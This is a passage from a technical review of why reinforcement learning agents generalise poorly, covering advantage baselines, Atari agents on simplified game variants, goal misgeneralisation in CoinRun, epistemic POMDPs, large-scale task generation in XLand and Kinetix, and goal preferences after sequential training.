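Under all three policies, moving right has a Q of 1 with the key and 0 without it. An agent trained on these values without the subtraction gets a full-sized update towards moving right each time it succeeds, and no update when it makes the same move without the key. If it is trained on the advantage instead, routine successes soon produce almost no update, and the rare mistake produces a large correction.

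The correction is somewhat crude. A value estimate that ignores the key counts being at the door without it as a bad result, whatever the agent does next. Under the random policy, even the correct move, going left to fetch the key, has an advantage of −0.657, barely better than the −0.695 for going right. The gap widens as the policy improves, and at 0.9 the advantages are −0.235 for going left and −0.994 for going right.

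The last row of the table also suggests why random actions failed to help in Key2Door. With two actions to choose from, an otherwise perfect agent still acts correctly 90% of the time when 20% of its actions are replaced with random ones. At that rate it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to location 6, so the random actions produce almost no counterexamples.

All of this depends on learning from a limited number of samples. If training used the exact policy gradient, averaged over everything the policy might do, subtracting the value would make no difference:

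$$\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,V\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s) = V\,\nabla\sum_a \pi(a\mid s) = V\,\nabla 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the subtracted terms cancel on average, but they may not in a small batch. For example, every sample from location 6 may show the agent moving right with the key. Raw values then push the agent hard towards moving right whether or not it has the key. The advantage keeps that push small, which limits the damage before a counterexample appears.

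Earlier work had shown that the subtracted number, called a baseline, can affect which option a learner settles on. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) gave a learner a choice between two options worth 1 and 0. With a baseline of −1, even the worthless option became more likely each time the learner picked it. Between 5% and 22% of runs settled on that option, depending on the step size. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, for a related method, using the value as the baseline keeps the best option's probability from vanishing. It attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than to reduced noise, which can remain unbounded with or without the baseline.

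In Suau's experiments, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions of Key2Door, Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, while those trained on raw values did badly in the test versions. REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, gave similar results. This seems to conflict with the earlier paper, where PPO used advantages and still failed. Suau attributes that failure to *normalisation*, which most versions of PPO use to rescale each batch of advantages to a standard spread. This can turn the tiny advantages of routine successes back into large ones. In a direct comparison on Key2Door, agents trained with normalisation failed the test and those trained without it did well, which supports the explanation.

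The weighting of rare cases may not explain the whole benefit. In the Frozen T-Maze, agents trained on raw values ended up with one fixed path for each signal, while those trained on advantages kept using several routes. That variety would also weaken the link between location and signal, so training on advantages may have helped partly by keeping agents from settling into fixed paths.

Larger batches, which are more likely to include rare cases, also helped agents trained on raw values in Key2Door and Diversion, but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. Suau's formula assumes that Q comes from the rewards the agent actually collected, so it no longer holds if a network estimates Q from the same incomplete representation. Suau tested the remedy only in these three small environments, which were designed to expose policy confounding, and draws no conclusion about more complex tasks.

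## Atari agents on simplified versions of their games

Atari games are a less contrived test of brittleness than purpose-built mazes and corridors, where results can't establish how common the problem is elsewhere. Professional designers made the games for human players, and researchers have used them for more than a decade to compare reinforcement learning methods.

In 2018 Farebrother, Machado and Bowling found that DQN agents did badly on more complex versions of Atari games they had mastered, but the low scores may just reflect the extra difficulty. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues therefore tested agents mainly on easier versions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). If people who have learned the original game do at least as well on the new version, added difficulty can't explain a sharp drop in an agent's score.

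### How a Pong agent finds the ball

In Pong, the agent controls one paddle and the game controls the other, which follows the ball's height with a small delay. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames during 100,000 frames of random play and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent can therefore infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which may be a more reliable cue than the ball itself because the ball flickers on the screen. The correlation appears in random play, so it comes from the game's rules, unlike policy confounding, which depends on how the agent behaves.

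Delfosse and colleagues noticed this shortcut because they had built agents whose decisions a person can read. Their SCoBots (successive concept bottleneck agents) receive a list of the objects in the game and their positions instead of an image. Fixed formulas turn the list into distances and speeds, and PPO trains a small network on these numbers. A decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests, then copies the network's choices. In one state from Skiing, for example, the tree steered right because the signed distance to the left flag was more than 15 pixels. In Pong, the tree relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

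Researchers often use importance maps to check agents that learn from the screen. These maps mark the parts of the image that most affect the agent's choice. In Pong, they marked the ball and both paddles, which makes the agent's play look sensible. Such a map can show that the opponent's paddle matters, but not that the agent is using it to locate the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the PPO agents that learned from images fell to about the level of random play. This result isn't conclusive for the PPO agents, because they had never seen a screen without an opponent. Another version keeps both paddles visible, but the opponent stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. An agent that relies on the opponent's vertical position will then often wait in the wrong place, even though it can still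 see the ball. This version should also be easier, since the opponent has less time to get into position.

The agents didn't need the shortcut to play well. SCoBots trained with the full list of objects scored 17.2 in ordinary Pong. Those trained without the opponent in their list scored 17.5, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible.

### Editing the game's memory

The version of Pong with the motionless opponent is part of a collection called HackAtari. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced the collection with 50 variations of 16 games, and by 2025 it had more than 200 variations of 33 games. The games' source code isn't public, so HackAtari changes values in the game's memory during play. In Pong, it checks the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses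 ten lanes of traffic, HackAtari can stop all the cars. In Space Invaders, it can move the player's shields one to three pixels to the right, a change that people often don't notice.

Blüml and colleagues compared six kinds of agent that learn from images: DQN, three variants of it (C51, M-DQN and i-DQN), PPO, and IMPALA, which collects experience from many copies of a game at once. The agents had trained on the ordinary games for 200 million frames, which is about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames a second. The games used sticky actions, which repeat the previous action at random, so the agents couldn't have succeeded by memorising button presses. Without further training, the agents then made 30 attempts at each of 32 variations of 17 games.

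For comparison, people recruited online played 15 of the games. Each person practised one ordinary game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one altered version of it for 15. The paper's main text gives the number of participants as both 128 and 134. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and the researchers excluded those who had stopped playing, had not finished every phase or had reported technical problems, which left 128. The figure of 134 is not explained there. With 128 people, each game had only eight or nine players on average.

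The study measures how much of a player's lead over random play survives the change:

$$\text{change} = \frac{(S_{\text{new}}-R_{\text{new}})-(S_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}})}{|S_{\text{old}}-R_{\text{old}}|}$$

S is the player's score and R is the score of random play on the same version. A change of −100% means that the player scores no better than random play. In Pong, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent stood still, while random play scored −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over random play therefore shrank from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85%.

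### What happened to the scores

People did better on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games. Most agents did much worse. The table gives average scores before and after the change for six of the games:

| Game and change | Random play | People | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still | −20.6 → −20.6 | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Freeway: cars stopped | 0 → 0.5 | 17.7 → 35.8 | 27 → 0 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
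| Space Invaders: shields moved three pixels | 138 → 126 | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 0 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Boxing: player coloured red | 1.5 → 1.1 | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 244 → 202 | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

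Difficulty is an especially unlikely explanation for the Freeway result, because the chicken only has to walk forward and people doubled their score. An agent that has learned to wait for nearby cars to pass might wait forever if the cars never move, though the study doesn't establish that this happened.

Whether each agent could cross the road also depended on where the cars had stopped. In a second version, with the stationary cars arranged differently, PPO scored 39, better than its 31 in ordinary Freeway. IMPALA scored only 11, although it had done well in the first arrangement.

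In Space Invaders, moving the shields by one pixel lowered DQN's score from 4,173 to 1,314 but didn't lower PPO's or i-DQN's. Moving them by three pixels also lowered i-DQN's score, from 3,225 to 1,037, but PPO kept most of its score.

IMPALA coped best of the agents that learn from images, but Blüml and colleagues report that it lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games. Judging by the published scores, one of the ten is Bowling, where IMPALA's score rose from 45 on the original game to 62 on the simplified one. Random play scored 63 and 90, so IMPALA was below random both times and the percentage means little. IMPALA's performance did collapse on the other nine games, and its average score was zero on four of them.

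IMPALA's average across all the altered games nevertheless stayed above the level of expert human players, but that average is a poor guide to how it did on a typical game. In the 15 games that people also played, it beat the experts' score on only five of the altered versions, though sometimes by a huge margin, such as 171,169 against 10,250 in Star Gunner. The experts' scores come from the ordinary games, and experts might have scored much higher on the easier, altered versions.

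It isn't clear why IMPALA did better. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its way of collecting data and smoother updates may have helped, and they note that it used a more complex network than the other agents. They didn't vary these features separately.

### Agents that see objects instead of pixels

Agents that work from objects rather than raw images lost less. The decision-tree SCoBots lost under 30% on 9 of the 15 games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach, blanking out the background and leaving only the relevant objects in the image. One version of this input marks where objects are but not their colours. With it, a PPO agent scored 96 in Boxing both before and after the colour change. In Pong, its score fell only from 19 to 12 when the opponent stood still, whereas the ordinary PPO agent's fell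 to −15.

Part of this advantage may come from shorter training. The agents with masked images trained for 40 million frames and the others for 200 million. Longer training eventually made agents worse at handling the ice in the Frozen T-Maze, so a fair comparison would train both kinds of Atari agent for the same number of frames.

Object-based agents also depend on people to choose which objects and relations to include, and the list used for SCoBots can't describe the walls of a maze well. The information about objects came from the game's memory and was almost perfectly accurate, although neural versions of these agents still learned well on most games when Delfosse and colleagues hid 5% of the objects and added noise to the positions.

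A better description of the scene can't help an agent that has never learned the behaviour the new version requires. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captive child, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points in total, so agents tend to stay there. HackAtari made the climb safe by removing the monkeys and coconuts, yet every kind of object-based agent scored zero, as did the ordinary PPO agent. These agents may have read the screen correctly and still failed, because their training had rewarded a way of playing that no longer earned anything.

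### Easier for people, but unfamiliar to the agents

Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently rely on shortcuts. Their results show severe brittleness, but a simplified game can still be unfamiliar to an agent, and failure on it doesn't show which cue the agent was using. The evidence for a shortcut is strongest in Pong, where the decision tree directly shows the cue that SCoBots use, and two separate changes to the opponent made agents that learn from images play worse.

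In Boxing, a change that is trivial for a person can be serious for an agent. The player's boxer is normally white and the opponent's black. The PPO agents saw the game in greyscale, where red becomes a fairly dark grey, so the two boxers may have looked much more alike to the agents than to a person. A person who is unsure which boxer is hers can press a button and see which one moves, but the agents had no reason to learn this because colour had been enough to tell the boxers apart during training.

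People also already know about cars, ladders and moving balls, while the agents started with no knowledge. The players may have known what would change, since the study's sample instruction page for Freeway states that all the cars are stopped. The comparison shows that a capable learner can handle these changes, but it can't establish that reinforcement training makes the agents brittle, because no agent in the study learned the same games from images by another method.

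People could also learn during their 15 minutes on the altered version, while the agents' networks stayed fixed. Fifteen minutes is 54,000 frames, or less than 0.03% of the agents' training, so the agents might have learned little from it even if their networks had been updated. Still, the study would be more informative if it also reported people's scores on their first attempt, before they had practiced the altered version.

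People always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may reflect practice. A group that played the ordinary game throughout would have shown how much. Practice could easily explain the rise from 238 to 287 in Space Invaders, but probably not the fivefold increase in Kangaroo.

Many of the players also had little skill to lose. In Boxing they did slightly worse than random play before the change, so their later score is almost no evidence of whether boxing skill carries over. In Pong, their gain of three points was a 55% improvement because they had started only 5.4 points above random. After its collapse, PPO scored −15 in Pong, about the same as the players had scored in the ordinary game. In altered Space Invaders, even DQN outscored them, with 475.

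Some of the variations weren't easier even for people. In Ms. Pac-Man, the players' lead over random play shrank by 37% in the new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the players were tired or had learned routes that didn't work in the new layout. The second explanation would be a human version of the agents' problem. The agents still did worse, and even M-DQN, the least affected, lost 67%. People also did slightly worse in the new version of Bank Heist, which replaces two banks with police cars that chase the player. All five kinds of agent tested on it scored zero, but because the police cars add danger, this is weaker evidence of brittleness than a failure on an easier game would be.

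A follow-up by an overlapping group of researchers also found brittleness, using different software. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games from scratch, which lets researchers change the rules directly instead of editing memory. They trained PPO agents on 15 of the games and tested them on altered versions without further training. The agents did worse on most of the versions, including some that were simpler and some that only changed how characters looked. Quirks of memory editing therefore can't fully explain the earlier collapses. The researchers also warn that some changes alter a game's goal, difficulty or best strategy, which makes scores before and after hard to compare.

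The rewritten games run fast enough for an agent to complete 100 million steps in under an hour on a single graphics processor. Researchers could therefore train new agents on each altered version, which would check its difficulty more directly than the scores of a few novice players. The paper also proposes varying the games' rules and appearance during training, so that an agent can't succeed by learning just one version.

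## Agents trained on generated levels

Varying a game during training should make an agent less dependent on the details of any one version, and a program can generate as many versions as researchers want. Between 2018 and 2024, researchers went from training agents on thousands of levels of one simple game to training them on billions of different tasks. The added variety made agents much less narrow, but mainly in the ways that the training tasks varied.

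### Closing the gap with more levels

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced a platform game called CoinRun. The player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt, and the coin is the only reward. A program builds the levels, so the experimenters could train an agent on one set and test it on another. Both sets came from the same program with the same settings, so the test levels were no harder on average.

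The experimenters trained PPO agents for 256 million steps each, using either a small network with three layers or a deeper one borrowed from IMPALA. The table gives the percentage of levels solved, averaged over five repetitions:

| Training levels | Small network: training levels | Small network: new levels | Deeper network: training levels | Deeper network: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
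| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Solving 67% of new levels after training on 100 is less impressive than it sounds. In a later version of CoinRun, a policy that couldn't see the screen still earned half the maximum score. If a blind policy did equally well in the original, agents trained on 100 levels kept only about a third of their lead over it on new levels.

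With 16,000 levels, the gap had almost disappeared. For the small network, this was partly because its training score had dropped by ten points. The deeper network lost almost nothing on its training levels, so the choice of network mattered as well as the number of levels. The number of levels needed to close the gap depended on the networks and training methods of 2018, so it is now mainly of historical interest. It also varied between games. In randomly generated mazes, an agent with the deeper network and a memory still solved 99% of its 16,000 training mazes but only 87% of new ones, and the gap didn't close until it had trained on roughly 100,000.

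More varied behaviour within the same levels also helped. With 500 training levels, adding random actions or increasing the entropy bonus improved performance on new levels more than standard remedies for overfitting did.

Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, extended the approach to a collection of 16 games called Procgen. In almost all of the games, agents overfitted small training sets, and they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on those levels and on new ones.

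One Procgen experiment imitated the usual way of training Atari agents. The levels came in a fixed order, and the agent reached each level only by finishing the one before. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels, which looked like steady progress. When the experimenters shuffled the order, the scores showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that applied to levels in general. They had rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so they had practised on only a small number of levels.

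### The coin that moved

CoinRun generates levels with different layouts and obstacles but always puts the coin at the far right, so an agent earns the same reward for running right as for seeking the coin, however many levels it trains on. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained PPO agents on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but generally ignored the coin.

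An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it anyway, so the number of coins collected means little without a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it. In the original experiment, agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if it had been invisible, so they may not have been completely indifferent to it.

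Langosco and colleagues call this failure *goal misgeneralisation*. The agent keeps its skills in the new setting but seems to use them in pursuit of something other than the intended reward. To tell this apart from incompetence, the paper compares two explanations of a trajectory τ:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p(\tau\mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

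The first is the probability of seeing τ from an agent that pursues some reward function R, averaged over possible reward functions. The second is the probability of seeing τ from a "device" d, a rule that maps each observation to an action without pursuing any goal. The weights η give the prior plausibility of each R or d. A policy counts as misgeneralising its goal if its test reward is low and the first probability is higher on average than the second.

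Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid, using trajectories they had constructed themselves. The method gave a 99.99% probability of goal pursuit for a trajectory that went straight to where the goal used to be, and 7% for one that wandered at random until it met a familiar path. The calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, so the conclusion about CoinRun is based on observing the agents' behavior.

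When the coin was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, agents missed far fewer coins in the test, and larger shares helped more. This is surprising because the agents had so little incentive to look for the coin. An agent that always ran right would have picked up roughly half of the misplaced coins in passing, so it would have lost only about 1% of its training reward.

The variation doesn't have to cover every case either. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the coin experiment and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere in the level. Agents in a maze needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner, then widened the region where the cheese could be. The agents kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large.

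It is also hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. For example, the CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level. When the experimenters made that wall permeable, the agent went through it and kept moving right in all 114 attempts in which it reached the wall. But the critic, the network that estimated values during training, gave its highest value just before the wall. The agent's policy network and the critic had apparently picked up different cues, although they were trained together on the same levels.

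The training reward sometimes doesn't determine which generalisation is right. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, but the goal's colour and shape had always gone together in training, so neither choice was wrong by the training reward. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour to maze agents trained on one goal or on two in sequence. Whether an agent favours colour or shape evidently depends on details of the set-up.

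The false correlation in CoinRun existed before training began, unlike the one in Suau and colleagues' maze. But to find it in advance, someone would have to think that the coin's position should vary, and the designers of a game with 100,000 different levels could easily believe they had varied enough.

### Not knowing which environment it is

Even a representative set of training levels may be too small for an agent to determine how a new level works. Ghosh argues that the agent should then behave quite differently from how ordinary training teaches it to. One example is the image-guessing game described earlier, in which the agent trained on 10,000 small pictures of clothing with ten possible labels. It lost 1 point for each wrong guess, and an attempt stopped after 20 guesses.

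Suppose the training images leave an agent unsure about a new picture. It could be a coat with probability 0.64, a pullover or a dress with probability 0.16 each, or a shirt with probability 0.04. Four strategies then give these results, ignoring the time limit for the two random ones:

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always guess "coat" | 7.2 |
| Guess at random, using the probabilities above | 3.0 |
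| Guess at random, using their square roots | 2.24 |
| Try the labels in order of probability | 0.6 |

The first strategy is right 64% of the time and otherwise makes 20 wrong guesses, so it averages 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 wrong guesses. The last strategy makes one wrong guess if the picture is a pullover, two if it is a dress and three if it is a shirt, for an average of 0.16 + 0.32 + 0.12 = 0.6.

The square roots give the best result for an agent that can't remember its earlier guesses. If such an agent guesses label y with probability π(y), it needs 1/π(y) guesses on average when y is correct. Its expected number of wrong guesses is therefore

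$$\sum_y \frac{p(y)}{\pi(y)} - 1,$$

which is smallest when π(y) is proportional to √p(y). Here that means guessing "coat" 44% of the time, "pullover" and "dress" 22% each, and "shirt" 11%.

All four strategies use the same knowledge of clothing, and they do equally well on any training image whose label the agent has learned with certainty. Ghosh compared the agent that repeats itself with one that guessed at random after its first mistake and one that worked by elimination. Both matched the repeating agent on the training images and did better on new ones.

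The same reasoning applies to any task with limited training levels. Many possible environments agree with everything the agent experienced in training but differ on levels it hasn't seen. In a new level, it is in one of these environments without knowing which. The best policy maximises the average reward over all of them,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr],$$

where D is the training experience, M is a possible environment and J_M(π) is the reward the policy would earn there. Ghosh calls this an *epistemic POMDP*. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the agent can't see everything that matters. In this case the screen may show the whole level, and what the agent can't see is which set of rules connects the screen to the reward. Good policies for such problems usually need memory, because each result rules out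 some of the possibilities.

The best policy may also include actions that were never the best choice in training. In one of Ghosh's examples, a robot has to find the otters in a zoo. It can read a hand-drawn map, or it can peek through the windows, which works 95% of the time in any zoo. The robot can learn to read every training map perfectly, so the map is the better choice in training. In a new zoo, peeking is better unless the robot can read more than 95% of unfamiliar maps correctly.

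An entropy bonus is an unreliable substitute for this kind of caution. A maze agent might do best by acting decisively in familiar-looking mazes and exploring at random in unfamiliar ones, but the bonus does not depend on how much the agent knows about each maze.

Ghosh and colleagues' remedy, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalises each for differing from a combination of all four. The combined policy keeps an action as an option if any of the four gives it a high probability. With 200 training levels, LEEP beat ordinary PPO on new levels in three of four Procgen games and matched it in the fourth. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training to below where it started, while LEEP avoided that decline.

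This argument applies when the agent can score perfectly in training by knowing the answer from the start, so it doesn't rule out using reinforcement training to produce agents that adapt. If the training tasks hide something the agent has to discover, the reward will favour discovering it.

### Training on millions or billions of tasks

DeepMind tested much greater variety in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world that Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) describe in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*. A program generates the terrain, the objects and the goals, such as holding a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one. The agent receives a description of its own goal and may have to compete or cooperate with other players.

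After training on 700,000 games, the agent earned some reward in every test task that people could solve, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag that it had never played. This is a modest standard, since satisfying the goal even briefly earns some reward. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task greatly improved the agent's score, while agents trained from scratch often failed completely. Variety alone wasn't enough, because reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of tasks did not succeed. The training program had to keep adjusting the tasks to what the agents could currently do.

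DeepMind's next agent, AdA, had to learn by trial and error within each task. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) added hidden rules to XLand. For instance, bringing two objects together might turn them into a third or make a necessary object disappear. Each trial lasted between 10 and 40 seconds. The world then reset, but the agent kept its memory for the next trial. Its network stayed fixed during testing, so any improvement came from what it remembered.

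The main version of AdA trained on tasks drawn from a pool of 25 billion. With extra trials, it improved on more than 80% of 1,000 new tasks generated in the same way. In one task designed by hand, it tried different combinations of objects until it found one that worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently. Ghosh's guessing agent lacked this behaviour. After eight trials, which take at most about five minutes, AdA scored nearly as well as a copy trained further on the test tasks. Learning to adapt across trials did not reduce its performance on the first attempt, which matched that of an agent trained with only one trial per task.

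On 30 hand-designed tasks, AdA improved about as quickly as human players. Comparing their absolute scores is less reliable because the players reported lag. AdA also solved some tasks that people couldn't, probably because those tasks demanded difficult control.

AdA's failures reflect the limits of its training. People could solve a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, but AdA couldn't, and such situations are extremely rare in XLand. Human demonstrations didn't fix failures of this kind. Training also limited how long agents kept improving on a task. Agents trained with up to six trials per task stopped improving after 13 trials, while agents trained with up to 24 trials and a longer memory continued to improve for more than half an hour.

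Agents trained on tasks from a pool of 200 million did worse on new tasks than agents of the same size trained on a pool of 25 billion, and the difference was greater for the larger network. Bauer and colleagues take this as a sign that large networks can overfit even a pool of 200 million tasks.

*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) varied the agent's body as well as its surroundings. Its program generated tens of millions of two-dimensional physics puzzles. In each, the agent controls motors and thrusters and has to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching anything red. Under these rules, the agent can control a walking robot, a car or a pinball table.

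Most of the random puzzles were trivial or impossible. Matthews and colleagues compare this mixture to the data used in the first stage of training a language model. To find useful puzzles, the training program gave each one a score of p(1 − p), where p is the agent's current success rate on that puzzle. Puzzles that the agent always or never solves score zero, and those it solves half the time score highest.

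After five billion steps, the agents solved most of the small handmade puzzles without having trained on them. They solved fewer of the medium-sized ones and progressed slowly and unevenly on the large ones. One likely reason is that random large puzzles are more often impossible, which leaves the agents less to learn from.

When trained further on the large puzzles, an agent with general training usually learned a new puzzle faster than one starting from scratch, though it learned more slowly in one puzzle with a thruster and large obstacles. In another puzzle, a car had to jump a gap, and it first had to reverse away from the target to build up speed, which lowered its reward. An agent trained only on this puzzle never reached the target in a billion steps. The general agent already succeeded about 5% of the time without practice, so further training had successes to reinforce, and the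 agent soon solved the puzzle reliably. Among their 74 handmade levels, Matthews and colleagues found only 2 where general training led to success in this way and training from scratch failed.

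## Agents trained on one task and then another

The Kinetix agents usually learned a new puzzle faster because they had already practised on millions of others. An agent that has practised only one task may keep preferring its old goal, or its network may no longer learn well.

Brown and Young measured such preferences in small mazes. Each maze was an eight-by-eight grid containing one object, such as a red cross. The agent earned 1 for reaching the object and lost 0.1 on each step that did not reach it. There were 12 goals, in three colours and four shapes. Brown and Young used PPO to train one agent on each goal for 3 million steps. They then trained copies of each agent for another 3 million steps on each of the eight red or black goals. This produced 96 agents trained in two stages, for a total of 108 agents.

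Each test maze contained two objects. Adding one new colour and two new shapes brought the total to 24 objects, which made 276 possible pairs, and each agent made 100 attempts at each pair. The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, so their choices could easily have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were quite consistent. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score, much like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicts how often the agent reaches one object before the other. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the agent's more frequent choice in the remaining quarter 89.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The 89.7% is an average over 298 agents, including 190 that had trained with a second,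 worthless object in the maze, and it leaves out near-ties.

The agents therefore kept behaving coherently when given unfamiliar choices. Agents in CoinRun did too, which is why their failure counted as goal misgeneralisation rather than incompetence. The test mazes had the same kind of layout as the training mazes, though, so we would expect the agents to find their way. A network that heads for whatever looks most like a cross would also choose consistently, so the scores don't show that the agents had goals in any richer sense.

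### What the first goal left behind

The agents' usual preference for shape over colour depended on the shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but one trained on a red diamond mostly chose red objects. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training through the second. After training on a blue diamond and then a red cross, an agent still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, although neither feature was rewarded in the second stage. Most agents ignored most objects, but those trained on goals with a wider variety of features pursued more objects, so a second task could make an agent less narrow.

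When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the new goal. An agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross did. This is probably because it was already heading for red objects, so it could do well at the second task without learning about crosses.

Each agent came from a single training run, so the individual examples are less reliable than the averages. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained over 1,000 agents in a similar maze and found that changing only the random seed could change whether an agent favoured colour or shape.

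### A model borrowed from animal learning

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that has only a few hidden, or latent, variables. In its simplest form, each feature has a value, and the value v of an object is the sum of its features' values. The probability of reaching an object that is alone in the maze is p = 1/(1+e^(−v)). Training raises p by gradient ascent, with an entropy bonus of strength τ to allow for imperfect performance. Each feature of the goal then changes in proportion to

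$$(1-\tau v)\,p\,(1-p).$$

Learning stops when the goal's value reaches 1/τ. Suppose that this limit is 1, all features start at 0, and all are equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond brings red and diamond to 0.5 each. If the next goal is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Only 0.5 is left to learn, and red and cross share it equally:

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
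|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

This arithmetic reproduces the main findings. Diamonds keep their value through the second stage, red gains value, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training. The order of the goals matters here only because they share a feature, as Brown and Young also observed.

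The idea comes from associative learning theory. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that an animal learns about cues in proportion to how far the outcome exceeds what those cues together predict. If a light already predicts food, an animal learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light, an effect called *blocking*. The factor (1 − τv) has the same role in Brown and Young's model. The theory also predicts *overshadowing*, in which most of the learning goes to the more noticeable of two cues, as it did to the cross when the cross appeared with red.

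The full model lets features differ in how quickly they gain value and lets training on one affect another. It has 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks have 4.8 million parameters each. Brown and Young fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, then used it to predict the choices of agents trained on two. The prediction error was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that used only the latest goal and 0.378 for treating every outcome as equally likely. The order of training mattered less than the examples might suggest. On the full data, a version that left out order had an error of 0.153, compared with 0.151 for the full model.

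### Why a second task can be hard to learn

Brown and Young's agents usually recovered quickly when the goal changed, so training on the first task affected which goal they pursued but did not prevent them from learning a new one. In other experiments, earlier training made it hard for agents to learn at all.

One possible cause is too little exploration. If the reward in the forked corridor moved to the dead end, an agent that took the upper passage 999 times in 1,000 would rarely find it, however adaptable its network. Another possibility is that the agent collects useful experience but can't learn from it because its network has lost plasticity, meaning it has become hard to change. In overwriting, the agent does learn the new task, but it loses the old skill because learning changes parameters that the old task depended on.

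If a fresh agent learns the new task better than the previously trained one, the earlier training did some harm. The cause could be poor exploration, lost plasticity or both, because the fresh agent has a more random policy as well as a new network. An experimenter can distinguish the two causes by training both networks on the same experience.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) did roughly this within a single task, which was to make a simulated four-legged robot run. An SAC agent that updated its network nine times per step, instead of the usual once, performed poorly. They then gave its replay buffer to a fresh agent with the same settings, which quickly approached the best possible performance, so the first agent had collected good enough data but couldn't learn from them.

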